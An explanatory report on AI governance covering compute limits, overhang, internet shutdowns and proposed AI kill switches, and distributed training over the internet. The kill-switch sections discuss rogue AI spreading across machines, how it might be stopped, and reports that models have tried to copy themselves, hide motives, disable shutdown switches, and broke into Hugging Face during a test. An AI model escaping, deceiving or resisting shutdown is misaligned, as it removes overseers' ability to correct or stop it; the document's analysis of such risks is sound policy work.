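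Most of the difference disappeared when the team compared designs at several scales. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, but 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If this trend extends to the training budgets of 2023, switching from LSTMs to Transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data reduces it by another factor of 3.7, again mainly in large runs. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the savings the team could explain.

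If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a stream of discoveries came from applying just two in ever larger training runs. Those gains would stop growing once the runs did. But the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million weights. Epoch AI is wary of the conclusion because it extends the results by a factor of about 100,000 and leaves out post-training.

A formula from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how strict the dependence on scale could be. The usual model multiplies the quality of methods, A, by training compute, T, to get ability:

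C = A × T

In this model better methods help at any scale. The paper contrasts it with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here, improving methods further adds nothing once A exceeds T, so if a treaty fixed T, ability would rise only until A reached T. The paper also offers a different explanation for the results of Gundlach and colleagues. Developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. Under a limit, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that work well in runs small enough to be allowed.

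Researchers may also need large experiments to discover new methods. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good in small tests but failed in large ones. Some techniques behind current models, such as training them to reason at length, would probably have done little for a model as small as GPT-2. A limit on single training runs would hamper this research less than a shortage of chips would, because developers could still run any number of experiments below the limit.

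The experiments by Patel and Han come closest to measuring progress at a constant scale. In training runs of at most 10^19 FLOP, newer data and recipes together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 a year. At that rate, the compute needed falls tenfold in about five years.

The figures from Gundlach and colleagues imply even slower progress. Without the two changes that depend on scale, the processing power needed would have fallen only 2.6-fold over eleven years. Their reconstruction also falls short of the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5. Even if methods that work at any scale accounted for that whole gap, the total reduction would be 17-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year.

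Both figures probably underestimate what developers could achieve under a limit, since they leave out post-training and data written by other models. They also make no allowance for another design as important as the Transformer. Epoch AI notes that models improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Developers could probably keep improving their data under a limit. AI systems might speed this up, because a program can filter a dataset, train a small model on the result and check its score. However, Patel and Han point out that most of the datasets they tested were selections from the same collection of web pages, and developers can improve a fixed collection only so far.

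A limit would therefore probably slow the improvement of methods as well as the growth of training runs. This makes the lower rates in the table more plausible for new abilities. The higher rates remain plausible for abilities that some model already has, because developers can copy them without new discoveries at the frontier.

### Longer inference and learning from stronger models

In the simplest form of longer inference, a model attempts the same problem many times and a program checks the answers. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, fifty attempts will produce at least one correct answer about 92% of the time. Reasoning models instead write out long chains of steps before they answer. On science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models improved about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute, according to an estimate cited by Epoch AI.

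*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a model that uses much more compute per answer might need only 10^24 FLOP of training to reach an ability that would take 10^26 in a model that answers at once. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and a US order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. Neither counted the compute that a model uses once it is in service, so a model could stay below both thresholds and still gain ability from that compute.

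The smaller Qwen model in Scher's comparison costs more to use than its larger predecessor because it writes much longer answers. Scher considers the extra cost a minor obstacle for someone with harmful aims, and cites a study in which a model produced working software exploits for about $24 each. The reader who disputed his estimate replied that the cost of inference still matters for the hardest tasks current models can do.

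Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, also weakens the link between training compute and ability. The small model learns from the larger one's outputs, so it does not have to work everything out from raw text. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute. The usual count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so it overstates the saving for a developer who starts without one.

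Distillation is much better at spreading abilities than at extending them, since someone must first train the stronger model. It would therefore do little to weaken a limit that came into force before anyone had built a dangerous model. If such a model already existed, smaller developers could distill it while staying far below the limit. Its owner could make this harder by restricting access, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI employees from Claude, but nobody can restrict access to an open-weight model in this way.

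### How soon frontier ability reaches consumer hardware

Inference takes so little hardware that people can run a capable model at home long before they could train one there. In July 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B became the first model in Scher's dataset to score 25 on the index he uses. Its weights fill about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, which is more than ten H100s can hold. Less than a year later LG's EXAONE 4.0 1.2B reached the same level with weights that fill about 2.4 gigabytes, so it can run on an ordinary laptop. The original GPT-4, the leading model of March 2023, scores 21.5, so GPT-4's level of ability on this index took at most 28 months to reach a laptop.

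A good gaming computer can run larger models, so it trails the frontier by less. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion weights. Compressed to half a byte each, the weights take up 15 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end graphics card. The model outperformed one with more than twice as many weights that had been released less than eight months earlier.

Test scores probably make the lag look shorter than it is. A very small model can't store nearly as many facts as a large one, and the reader who debated the estimates with Scher could not explain EXAONE's result. Still, one to two and a half years is a short time for a government to respond. A limit on training would not easily lengthen the lag, because models of this size take so little compute to train. Scher estimates that training Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the European threshold.

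### The overhang argument

Some opponents of a pause fear it would end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Suppose governments banned larger training runs for five years while chip companies increased the world's computing capacity 2.5-fold a year. When the ban ended, developers would have access to nearly 100 times as much computing power, along with any better methods found in the meantime. *Cruxes for overhang*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calls this situation, in which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they were free to do so, an "overhang".

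A rapid catch-up would give safety researchers less time with each new generation of models and society less time to adapt. AI Impacts suggests that if such a catch-up were certain, it might be better not to pause and instead let a steady shortage of compute keep progress smooth. The case for a pause depends largely on whether developers would return to the level they would have reached without it or resume their old rate of progress from where they stopped.

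AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for similar jumps in technologies that rely on one important input, such as engines for vehicles or steel for large structures, and found none. Land speed records came closest, but the rapid growth did not last, and few people worked on the technology. The US navy showed a somewhat similar pattern between the world wars, but the navies of the other great powers did not, and AI Impacts thought international politics explained their size better than technology did.

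One reader of the post objected that most technologies advance only as fast as research on them, so a pause doesn't build up potential for faster progress later. AI may instead depend mainly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. This seriously weakens the historical comparison, because calculations of chip supply show that unused computing capacity could accumulate, even if nothing similar happened with ships or cars.

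The size of the jump is also in dispute. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a post written in 2023, distinguishes the claim that a pause does net harm from the weaker claim that it helps less than it seems to. It cites the shortage of AI chips at the time as evidence against a sharp jump. A commenter replied that a three-year pause could bring three new generations of chips, each four times better, so the same money would buy 64 times as much computing power. That figure is probably far too high. At the historical improvement of 30% a year, a dollar would buy about 2.2 times as much after three years. Most of the overhang would come from the increase in the number of chips.

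The website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book rejects the argument for a different reason. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* says that intelligence probably has threshold effects. Intelligence evolved gradually from chimpanzee level to human level, but its consequences did not grow gradually. If AI follows the same pattern, keeping every chip in use would not guarantee society time to adapt.

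Even if AI developers caught up completely after a pause, it would still have gained time, because models would have been less capable while it lasted than they would otherwise have been. The size of the overhang would depend on what the pause covered. If it banned only large training runs, companies could still buy chips for inference and later switch them to training. If governments also stopped chip production, only better methods would accumulate. Governments could further reduce the jump in capabilities by raising the limit in steps rather than lifting it all at once.

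## Cutting the internet or switching AI systems off

A shutdown could be used to stop an AI system that has already spread to many machines, or to stop companies from building new ones. Limits on chips and training compute take months or years to have much effect, so a government in an emergency would look for something faster. The usual suggestions are to cut the internet or to make AI companies install an emergency switch, or "kill switch".

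### Stopping a system that has already spread

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, considered the worst case. A rogue AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens human welfare on a large scale and the survival of the US government. By "rogue" he means that the system acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. He looked only at technical measures with worldwide reach that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice, which excludes local steps such as cutting the power to a data centre.

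One option is to shut down the global internet so that the AI could no longer copy itself to new machines or coordinate its existing copies. Vermeer examined three ways to do this.

The first method uses the routing system. The internet consists of roughly 200,000 networks, each controlled by one organisation. Through the border gateway protocol (BGP), each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. If a network withdraws its announcements, the others can no longer direct traffic to it. Very large carriers known as Tier 1 providers own the internet's backbone. If all of them withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the entire internet would probably become unreachable.

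The US government could perhaps force American carriers to do this, which might isolate the United States from the rest of the world. But most Tier 1 providers are probably based elsewhere, and nobody publishes a full list of them. Monitoring systems would detect the abrupt change and might reverse it automatically. An attacker could instead target the digital certificates behind BGPSec, a security system for routing announcements. These certificates depend on only five regional registries, but few networks use BGPSec. In an unrepresentative survey from 2022, only 15% of participants had reviewed or tested an early version.

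Vermeer thinks the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use, might be an easier target. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system, using nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of these organisations are based in US territory, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Many other servers keep local copies of the root records, so a shutdown would take effect gradually. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after a day. People would then find the internet almost unusable, but a capable AI might still use it by saving the numerical addresses it needed and connecting to them directly, because the cables and routers would keep working.

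The third way is to disconnect the cables. More than 1,000 internet exchange points each link two or more networks, and undersea cables reportedly carry more than 99% of the traffic between continents. Over 600 undersea cables were active or planned in early 2025. But traffic is concentrated, and Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of it.

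Even then, smaller routes and satellite links would remain. Large online companies also have private fibre networks, and some have private undersea cables, which bypass the public exchange points. Disconnecting every exchange point by hand would require thousands of people to unplug cables at hundreds of sites, with the consent of nearly every country. Vermeer considers this infeasible unless governments first rebuild the internet with a way to disconnect it quickly.

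None of these methods would remove the AI from machines it had already reached. People would have to do that separately, organising the work without the internet and coping with the loss of financial systems, public safety services and the controls of some critical infrastructure.

### Electromagnetic pulses and hostile software

Vermeer also considered attacking the hardware with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons detonated at high altitude. A pulse can reach a field strength of 50,000 volts per metre on the ground, which induces about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna and could destroy small components connected to it. But for each explosion, the field would exceed 75% of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would therefore take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions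 would have to be spread out in time because the atmosphere must recover after each one.

Many chips might survive the pulses. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, and large data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings. The pulses might do more damage to power lines than to chips. That could deprive the AI of electricity, but people would lose it too, along with equipment they needed to fight back. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the method may not be viable. If the authorities knew which data centres to target, they could cut the power there with far less damage.

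The remaining option is to attack the rogue AI with other software. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread from machine to machine and use up the processing power the AI needs, and "hunter/killer AI", which would find the AI and delete it. He rates both as more likely to work than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, but nobody has built them for this purpose. The restrictions needed to keep a hunter/killer AI under human control might make it too weak to win, but without them it could become a second rogue AI. The hunter's main advantage would be hardware, because its operators could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal processing power from many scattered devices.

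Vermeer concludes that no existing tool would work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide, so governments should focus on prevention and on plans agreed with other countries in advance. He is much more optimistic about an AI whose location is known. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes him as calling a local cut-off "probably technically trivial", because it can be as simple as unplugging a cable. Vermeer believes local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen so far.

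### National shutdowns in Egypt and Iran

Cutting off a single country is much easier than cutting off the world. Egypt did it in 2011, during the protests against President Hosni Mubarak. Shortly after midnight on 28 January, the main internet providers withdrew about 3,500 BGP routes almost simultaneously, according to the monitoring firm Renesys. They acted on government orders, and Vodafone said Egyptian law obliged it to comply. Roughly nine-tenths of Egypt's networks became unreachable from abroad. Noor, a smaller provider whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed online for about three more days. Some Egyptians still got online by dialling foreign providers over ordinary telephone lines.

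Service returned on 2 February, after five days. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated the direct loss at $90 million at least, or about $18 million a day. That figure did not include the wider harm to businesses such as tourism and call centres.

Iran was better prepared for a long shutdown. The state controls the country's international connections and has spent years building a domestic network, so it can block foreign traffic while keeping some banking, government and local services running. On 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests, it cut access to the global internet, and traffic between Iran and the rest of the world fell close to zero within hours. Access began to return only in late January. Estimates put the cost at tens of millions of dollars a day. Some people stayed connected through smuggled Starlink satellite terminals, which the authorities tried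 to jam.

Both governments could act quickly because they had power over the few companies or gateways that carried their countries' foreign traffic. Nobody has such power over the global internet. The shutdowns also left computers running, so a data centre in Cairo or Tehran could have kept calculating throughout, as long as it had electricity.

### What AI development needs from a network

Training depends on fast links that are mostly short cables within a building or campus, and these work without the public internet. If a government cut a site's outside links, a training run there could continue with the equipment already in place.

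Developers usually have their training data in place as well, because they collect text from the web over months or years and store copies. A collection of 15 trillion word fragments, at about four bytes each, takes up about 60 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives that a courier could carry. Without the internet, developers could not gather new pages, but they could still improve their selection from the old ones.

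Cutting the internet would make it harder for staff to manage a training run. Engineers often supervise training from offices far away, the data centre may belong to a cloud provider, and code, login systems and software updates may be hosted elsewhere. But a run does not need constant human attention. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and its software handled nearly all of them without much human help. If a run did stop, engineers could travel to the site and restart it. A company that expected a cut could keep a team there and store everything it needed locally.

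Cutting the internet would disrupt some post-training. Developers could still train a model in mathematics and programming on an isolated cluster, because a program at the same site can check the answers. Training it to do research on the live web requires a connection, although developers could use saved pages for some of this work.

Cutting the internet would also break public internet links between data centres, including those used for distributed training, in which chips at separate sites train one model. Links over private fibre might survive. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have private fibre networks and own much of the world's AI hardware.

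Customers, in contrast, depend almost entirely on the public internet. A cut would stop most people from using ChatGPT or Claude and deprive developers of income. In the short term this could help research, because developers could use the idle chips for training or experiments. In the long term, a developer without income could not pay for electricity, rent or new chips. Chip factories and their suppliers would also struggle to coordinate orders and deliveries. A long cut could therefore stop AI development, but it would do so by crippling the whole economy.

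In an emergency, a cut could still help by making it harder for a model to attack outside computers or send copies of its weights to them. It would not stop anyone from running an open-weight model on hardware they already had, and it would do little to slow a well-prepared developer. Even if a cut as long as Egypt's paused a 100-day training run for its whole duration, the run would finish only five days late. A government that wanted to stop training could instead order the data centre's owner to stop, or disconnect the centre's power. This would take effect just as fast, cost far less and leave the rest of the country online.

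### American proposals for an emergency switch

Politicians in Washington and California proposed powers of this more targeted kind in 2026. Their proposals differ mainly in who could order a shutdown.

| Proposal | Who would decide | What it would reach | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Large commercial AI systems | In committee in mid-September |
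| AI Emergency Button Act | The company that developed the system | Advanced models sold in the United States | A senator blocked fast passage on 16 September |
| California's recommendations | State officials, if the developer cannot or will not act | Advanced models that pose an imminent danger | The governor had draft legislation in late November |

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would require companies to be able to stop a model's inference, end or suspend users' access to it and shut it down entirely. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a serious incident had occurred, the department could order a company to take any of these steps. It could do so if, for example, a model interfered with a shutdown instruction, pursued goals that nobody had given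 it, or acted in an unintended way that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage.

A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the request would not suspend the order. The company could also go to court. Refusing to comply could cost it up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, which would ruin a company near the bill's revenue threshold but not necessarily one of the largest.

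The revenue threshold is $500 million a year from the technology. The bill also covers only systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, that sum buys 40 million chip-hours, or about 6 × 10^25 FLOP at the speed and utilisation assumed earlier. As chips get cheaper and methods improve, developers could build ever more capable systems for less than $100 million. The department could respond by changing the definitions, which it would have to update every year. A company that kept all its models to itself would remain outside the bill's initial definition, however large those models were.

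The bill may also not cover the kind of incident that made it prominent. The draft dates from 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Lieu later cited such break-ins as a reason to pass the bill before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). But the bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately provoking a system to find its flaws, and the bill specifies that it takes place in a controlled environment. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion no longer applies once a model escapes, but the wording is ambiguous.

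Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require any advanced model sold in the United States to have an off switch controlled by the company. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can stop. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul, another Republican, objected that such an open-ended rule could affect search engines and medical software. He proposed a committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. The bill could still proceed by the slower ordinary route. However, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 15 September that none of the AI bills then before Congress had a timetable for a vote.

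On 18 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order giving state agencies until 16 November to report on whether a mandatory AI "kill switch" was feasible, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that in 2024 he vetoed a similar idea, SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. The bill's definition of a full shutdown included stopping training.

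The resulting report recommends letting state officials halt a model if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would apply immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Developers would also have to show that they could shut down their models.

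These recommendations have no legal force unless the state legislature enacts them. On 23 November Newsom announced that his administration had drafted legislation, Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. He wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office, but they were not due back in Sacramento until 7 December.

### Would a switch work?

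A common objection is that no single switch could turn off a modern AI system. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that companies can turn off individual servers, but the strongest systems run on many computers at once. California's report acknowledges this and, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026), proposes several layers of intervention instead of an on-off switch. The House bill would likewise have officials consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version. Such steps also partly answer Paul's objection, since a hospital could keep a working system while the newest model was offline.

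A capable model might also resist. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that models can copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives or disable the switch, and reports that developers have already caught models trying all three. This is a serious objection to a switch that exists only as software on the same system, but it has less force against cutting the power to servers whose location is known. If the model has already copied its weights to machines outside the company's control, the company's switch cannot reach them, and the authorities face the situation that Vermeer studied. The switch therefore has to work before the model copies itself, which depends on monitoring. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School, whom Hall interviewed, adds that companies need to decide in advance how to respond to trouble.

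Vermeer told Hall that companies also have little incentive to use a switch, even where one is trivial to build, because a shutdown disrupts their operations and may help their competitors. This is the main weakness of Kennedy's proposal. The House bill and California's recommendations avoid it by giving the final decision to officials, who may have to act on incomplete information. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise that rehearsed such decisions. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

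Even a perfect off switch would do little to stop the development of new models. The actions listed in the House bill all concern existing systems, and none mentions training. A company under a shutdown order would have to preserve the model's weights, which would help investigators but also allow the company to restart the model later or build a successor from it. California's report comes closer to a limit on development. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), it recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. That cap would apply to only one way of doing research, so developers could still build larger models by other means.

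Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall a switch that would stop training as well. Every data-centre chip would stop working unless it received a signal from the authorities each minute. If the signal came over the public internet, cutting the internet would stop training too. But the method would work only on chips built or modified to require the signal, and many millions of existing chips do not require it. It would also create a new danger, because anyone who blocked the signal could shut down every data centre that relied on it.

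## Training one model across many sites over the internet

Limits on large data centres work only if developers cannot train a frontier model without one. Distributed training over ordinary long-distance networks could let them do so. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two versions that policy debates often confuse. In the first, a single company coordinates several of its own data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. In the second, many independent owners pool their chips over the internet. Both use similar methods, but the company's sites are large and easy to find, while the independent owners' sites may be small and scattered across many countries.

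### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In ordinary training, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model. At every step, each group processes a different portion of the data and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then average their results and all make the same change, which keeps the copies identical. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, chips update one another in this way several times a second.

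For a model with 10 billion weights, one set of changes comes to 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits, at two bytes per weight. Each group has to send its own set and receive the average, so it transfers 320 gigabits per step.

| Connection | Speed | Time for one exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Fast link inside a cluster | 400 gigabits per second | 0.8 seconds |
| Link between data centres | 10 gigabits per second | 32 seconds |
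| Good office connection | 1 gigabit per second | 5 minutes |
| Home connection (upload speed) | 60 megabits per second | 89 minutes |

For a model of this size, the calculations in each step take about 0.8 seconds, according to *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025). On the home connection, the chips would sit idle for more than 99.9% of the time. Real clusters do better than the table suggests, because many chips send their shares over separate links at once.

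Larger models make the problem worse. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. At four bytes per weight, one exchange over the same home connection would take about eight days. The training run had about 235,000 steps, so with one exchange per step it would take roughly 5,000 years.

### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

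In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which lets each site train alone for many steps at a time.

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy for a fixed number of steps, H, without contacting the others. The chips within a site still exchange results at every step over fast links.
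3. Each site compares its new weights with the old ones to find its total change.
4. The sites average these changes.
5. A second procedure applies the average to the shared model. It also adds momentum, so a weight that moved in the same direction in earlier rounds moves a little further.
6. Every site replaces its own copy with the updated model, and the next round begins.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two sites train it to 1.10 and 1.04. The changes of 0.10 and 0.04 average 0.07, so the shared weight becomes 1.07, plus any momentum. If H is 100, the sites exchange data once where ordinary training would do so 100 times. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the final model worse.

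Charles and colleagues measured this effect by training models of 35 million to 10 billion weights with both DiLoCo, with H set to 30, and ordinary training. They compared the models' loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. With eight sites, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9% higher than ordinary training's for the smallest model but 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion weights. With two sites, DiLoCo's loss was slightly lower than ordinary training's from 2.4 billion weights upwards. The trend was less clear with four sites, where DiLoCo's loss was 0.18% higher at 4 billion weights and 0.29% higher at 10 billion.

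Small differences in loss can represent a lot of compute. Epoch AI calculates from these results that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the pattern continued to 10,000 sites, a developer would need about six times as much compute as in a single cluster. The 10,000-site figure is a large extrapolation, since the study covered only up to eight sites.

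The team also used simulations to estimate the network speed needed to keep chips busy half the time while training a model with 405 billion weights. Ordinary training would need 126.5 gigabits per second between sites. DiLoCo would need 2 gigabits per second with H at 100 and 0.7 with H at 300. Many data centres have connections this fast, but the home connection in the table has less than a tenth of the speed needed.

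Developers can reduce the traffic further by rounding the changes to fewer digits or by sending only the largest ones and saving the rest for later rounds. They can also send the model in pieces while training continues.

### Sites that no longer wait for one another

In the original method, every site has to finish its steps before any can continue, so one slow or broken site delays them all. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A central program collects one piece of the model at a time from whichever sites are ready. It can proceed with a single site but waits briefly for others if there is time. It also gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. A site that fails can later fetch the current model and rejoin.

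The Google team tested the method against simulated breakdowns in a system of 1.2 million chips. If each chip fails once a year on average, one fails somewhere every 26 seconds. Ordinary training, even with software that removes broken chips and carries on, would do useful work 58% of the time. Splitting the chips into eight independent groups raised this to 88%. Models with 5 billion weights scored almost the same on text tests whichever way the team trained them, 69.8 against 69.7. However, only the simulation involved millions of chips, and the real experiments used thousands.

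Another test combined two generations of Google's chips that ran at different speeds. When the program waited for all eight groups, they did useful work 84% of the time. When it used results from whichever group finished first, the chips lost no time, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the brief wait brought the score back to 37.0 without leaving any chips idle. Developers could therefore use older or slower hardware in the same training run.

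*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), a post on Google DeepMind's website, reports that the team trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States. The links between the regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods over such distances. Models trained with the new method averaged 64.1% on the post's tests, compared with 64.4% for models trained the ordinary way.

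The experiment's model, with 12 billion weights, is far smaller than a frontier model, but the experiment used the kind of connection that large companies already have between their data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a company could spread a ten-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Epoch expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they try this. A cap on the size of individual sites would give them a reason to try it sooner.

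### Models trained over the public internet

The largest well-documented run of this kind is Covenant-72B (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). The model has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Anyone with suitable hardware could join. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, and each round included at most 20 of them, with an average of 16.9.

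The team combined a version of DiLoCo with heavy compression. Each participant sent only one in every 64 changes, rounded to two bits, which cut the data sent by a factor of more than 146. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged results for about 70 seconds, so their chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet, was about a seventh of the size and needed 8.3 minutes of communication for every 38 minutes of training.

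Training takes about six operations per weight per token, which allows a rough comparison with Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Model | Year | Weights | Total FLOP | Participants | Grok 4's FLOP as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved only, up to 14 sites at once | 8,000 |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved only | 1,700 |
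| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Open, up to 20 at once | 1,100 |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Open, 330 in total | 19,000 |

The gap to the frontier is wider still if developers have since completed larger runs.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, scored 65.6%. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and Consilience scored 24.2%, which is about what guessing among four answers would produce. Covenant-72B did worse than Llama 2 70B on several other tests, including one of everyday reasoning, where it scored 80.6% against 84.3%.

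Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and training recipes make these comparisons inexact. Covenant-72B was trained on about half as many tokens as Llama 2 70B, but with newer methods and better data, which may have offset some loss from training over the internet. The result shows that a distributed project can produce a working model of this size, but not that it could match a company using the same data in an ordinary cluster.

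A rival company, 0G Labs (2026), claims an earlier and larger success. It says that it and China Mobile trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025, over connections of 1 gigabit per second. The claim comes from a press release, in which the company also promised to retrain the model publicly and release it. The number of weights alone is also a poor measure of the size of a training run, because a developer can train a very large model on little data.

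### Memory, reliability and the number of chips

With DiLoCo, each site must hold the whole model. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the chips also store recent changes and running averages. For 72 billion weights, that is about 1.15 terabytes. The project therefore expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which together have about 1.5 terabytes of memory. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need nearly 11 terabytes, or about 60 of these chips at every site.

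Pluralis Research, an AI company, avoided this requirement by giving each participant only one part of the model. *Agora* (2026) describes how 330 participants, most with consumer graphics cards, trained Pluralis-8B this way over 40 days. The participants have to pass intermediate results to one another continually, but chips spend a smaller share of their time waiting for these results when the model is larger. Epoch AI explains that doubling the width of a model's layers doubles this traffic but quadruples the calculation. Nobody has yet shown that the approach works over the internet at anything near frontier scale.

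Open participation also lets in people who submit careless or dishonest work. The Covenant team used a program to test whether each participant's changes improved the model, and whether they helped more on that participant's assigned data than on other data. On average, 24.4 participants submitted changes in each round, but only 16.9 contributed to the shared model. Participation was also lower than planned, so the team had to extend its training schedule. Such projects depend on large companies more than their openness suggests. Covenant's participants exchanged all their changes through Cloudflare's storage service.

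The biggest obstacle is the number of chips. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, repeating Grok 4's training run in 100 days would take about 145,000 H100s. A site like Covenant's, with eight B200s, is equivalent to about 18 H100s, so the project would need about 8,000 such sites working at once. If Epoch's sixfold penalty for very large numbers of sites is right, the project would need nearly 50,000. At about $15,000 per H100-equivalent, the chips for each site would cost roughly $270,000.

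### How far the approach could grow

Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest projects training models over the internet had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year, while compute for frontier runs grew fivefold a year. If both rates continued, the internet projects would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch doubts that they could find enough chips.

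Kryś and colleagues looked at two earlier networks to see how large such a project might become. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak. At that speed, a network could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to the training run for GPT-4. They warn that AI training is very different work, so this comparison gives only a rough idea of scale. The other network was Bitcoin, whose equipment was worth about $30 billion. That much money could buy a one-gigawatt AI data centre able to complete a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. However, Bitcoin's machines cannot train AI models, and their owners bought them because the network paid them to run the machines.

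From these examples, Epoch concludes that internet training projects could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold but are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade. The range is wide because it is unclear whether anyone would pay for a network on that scale.

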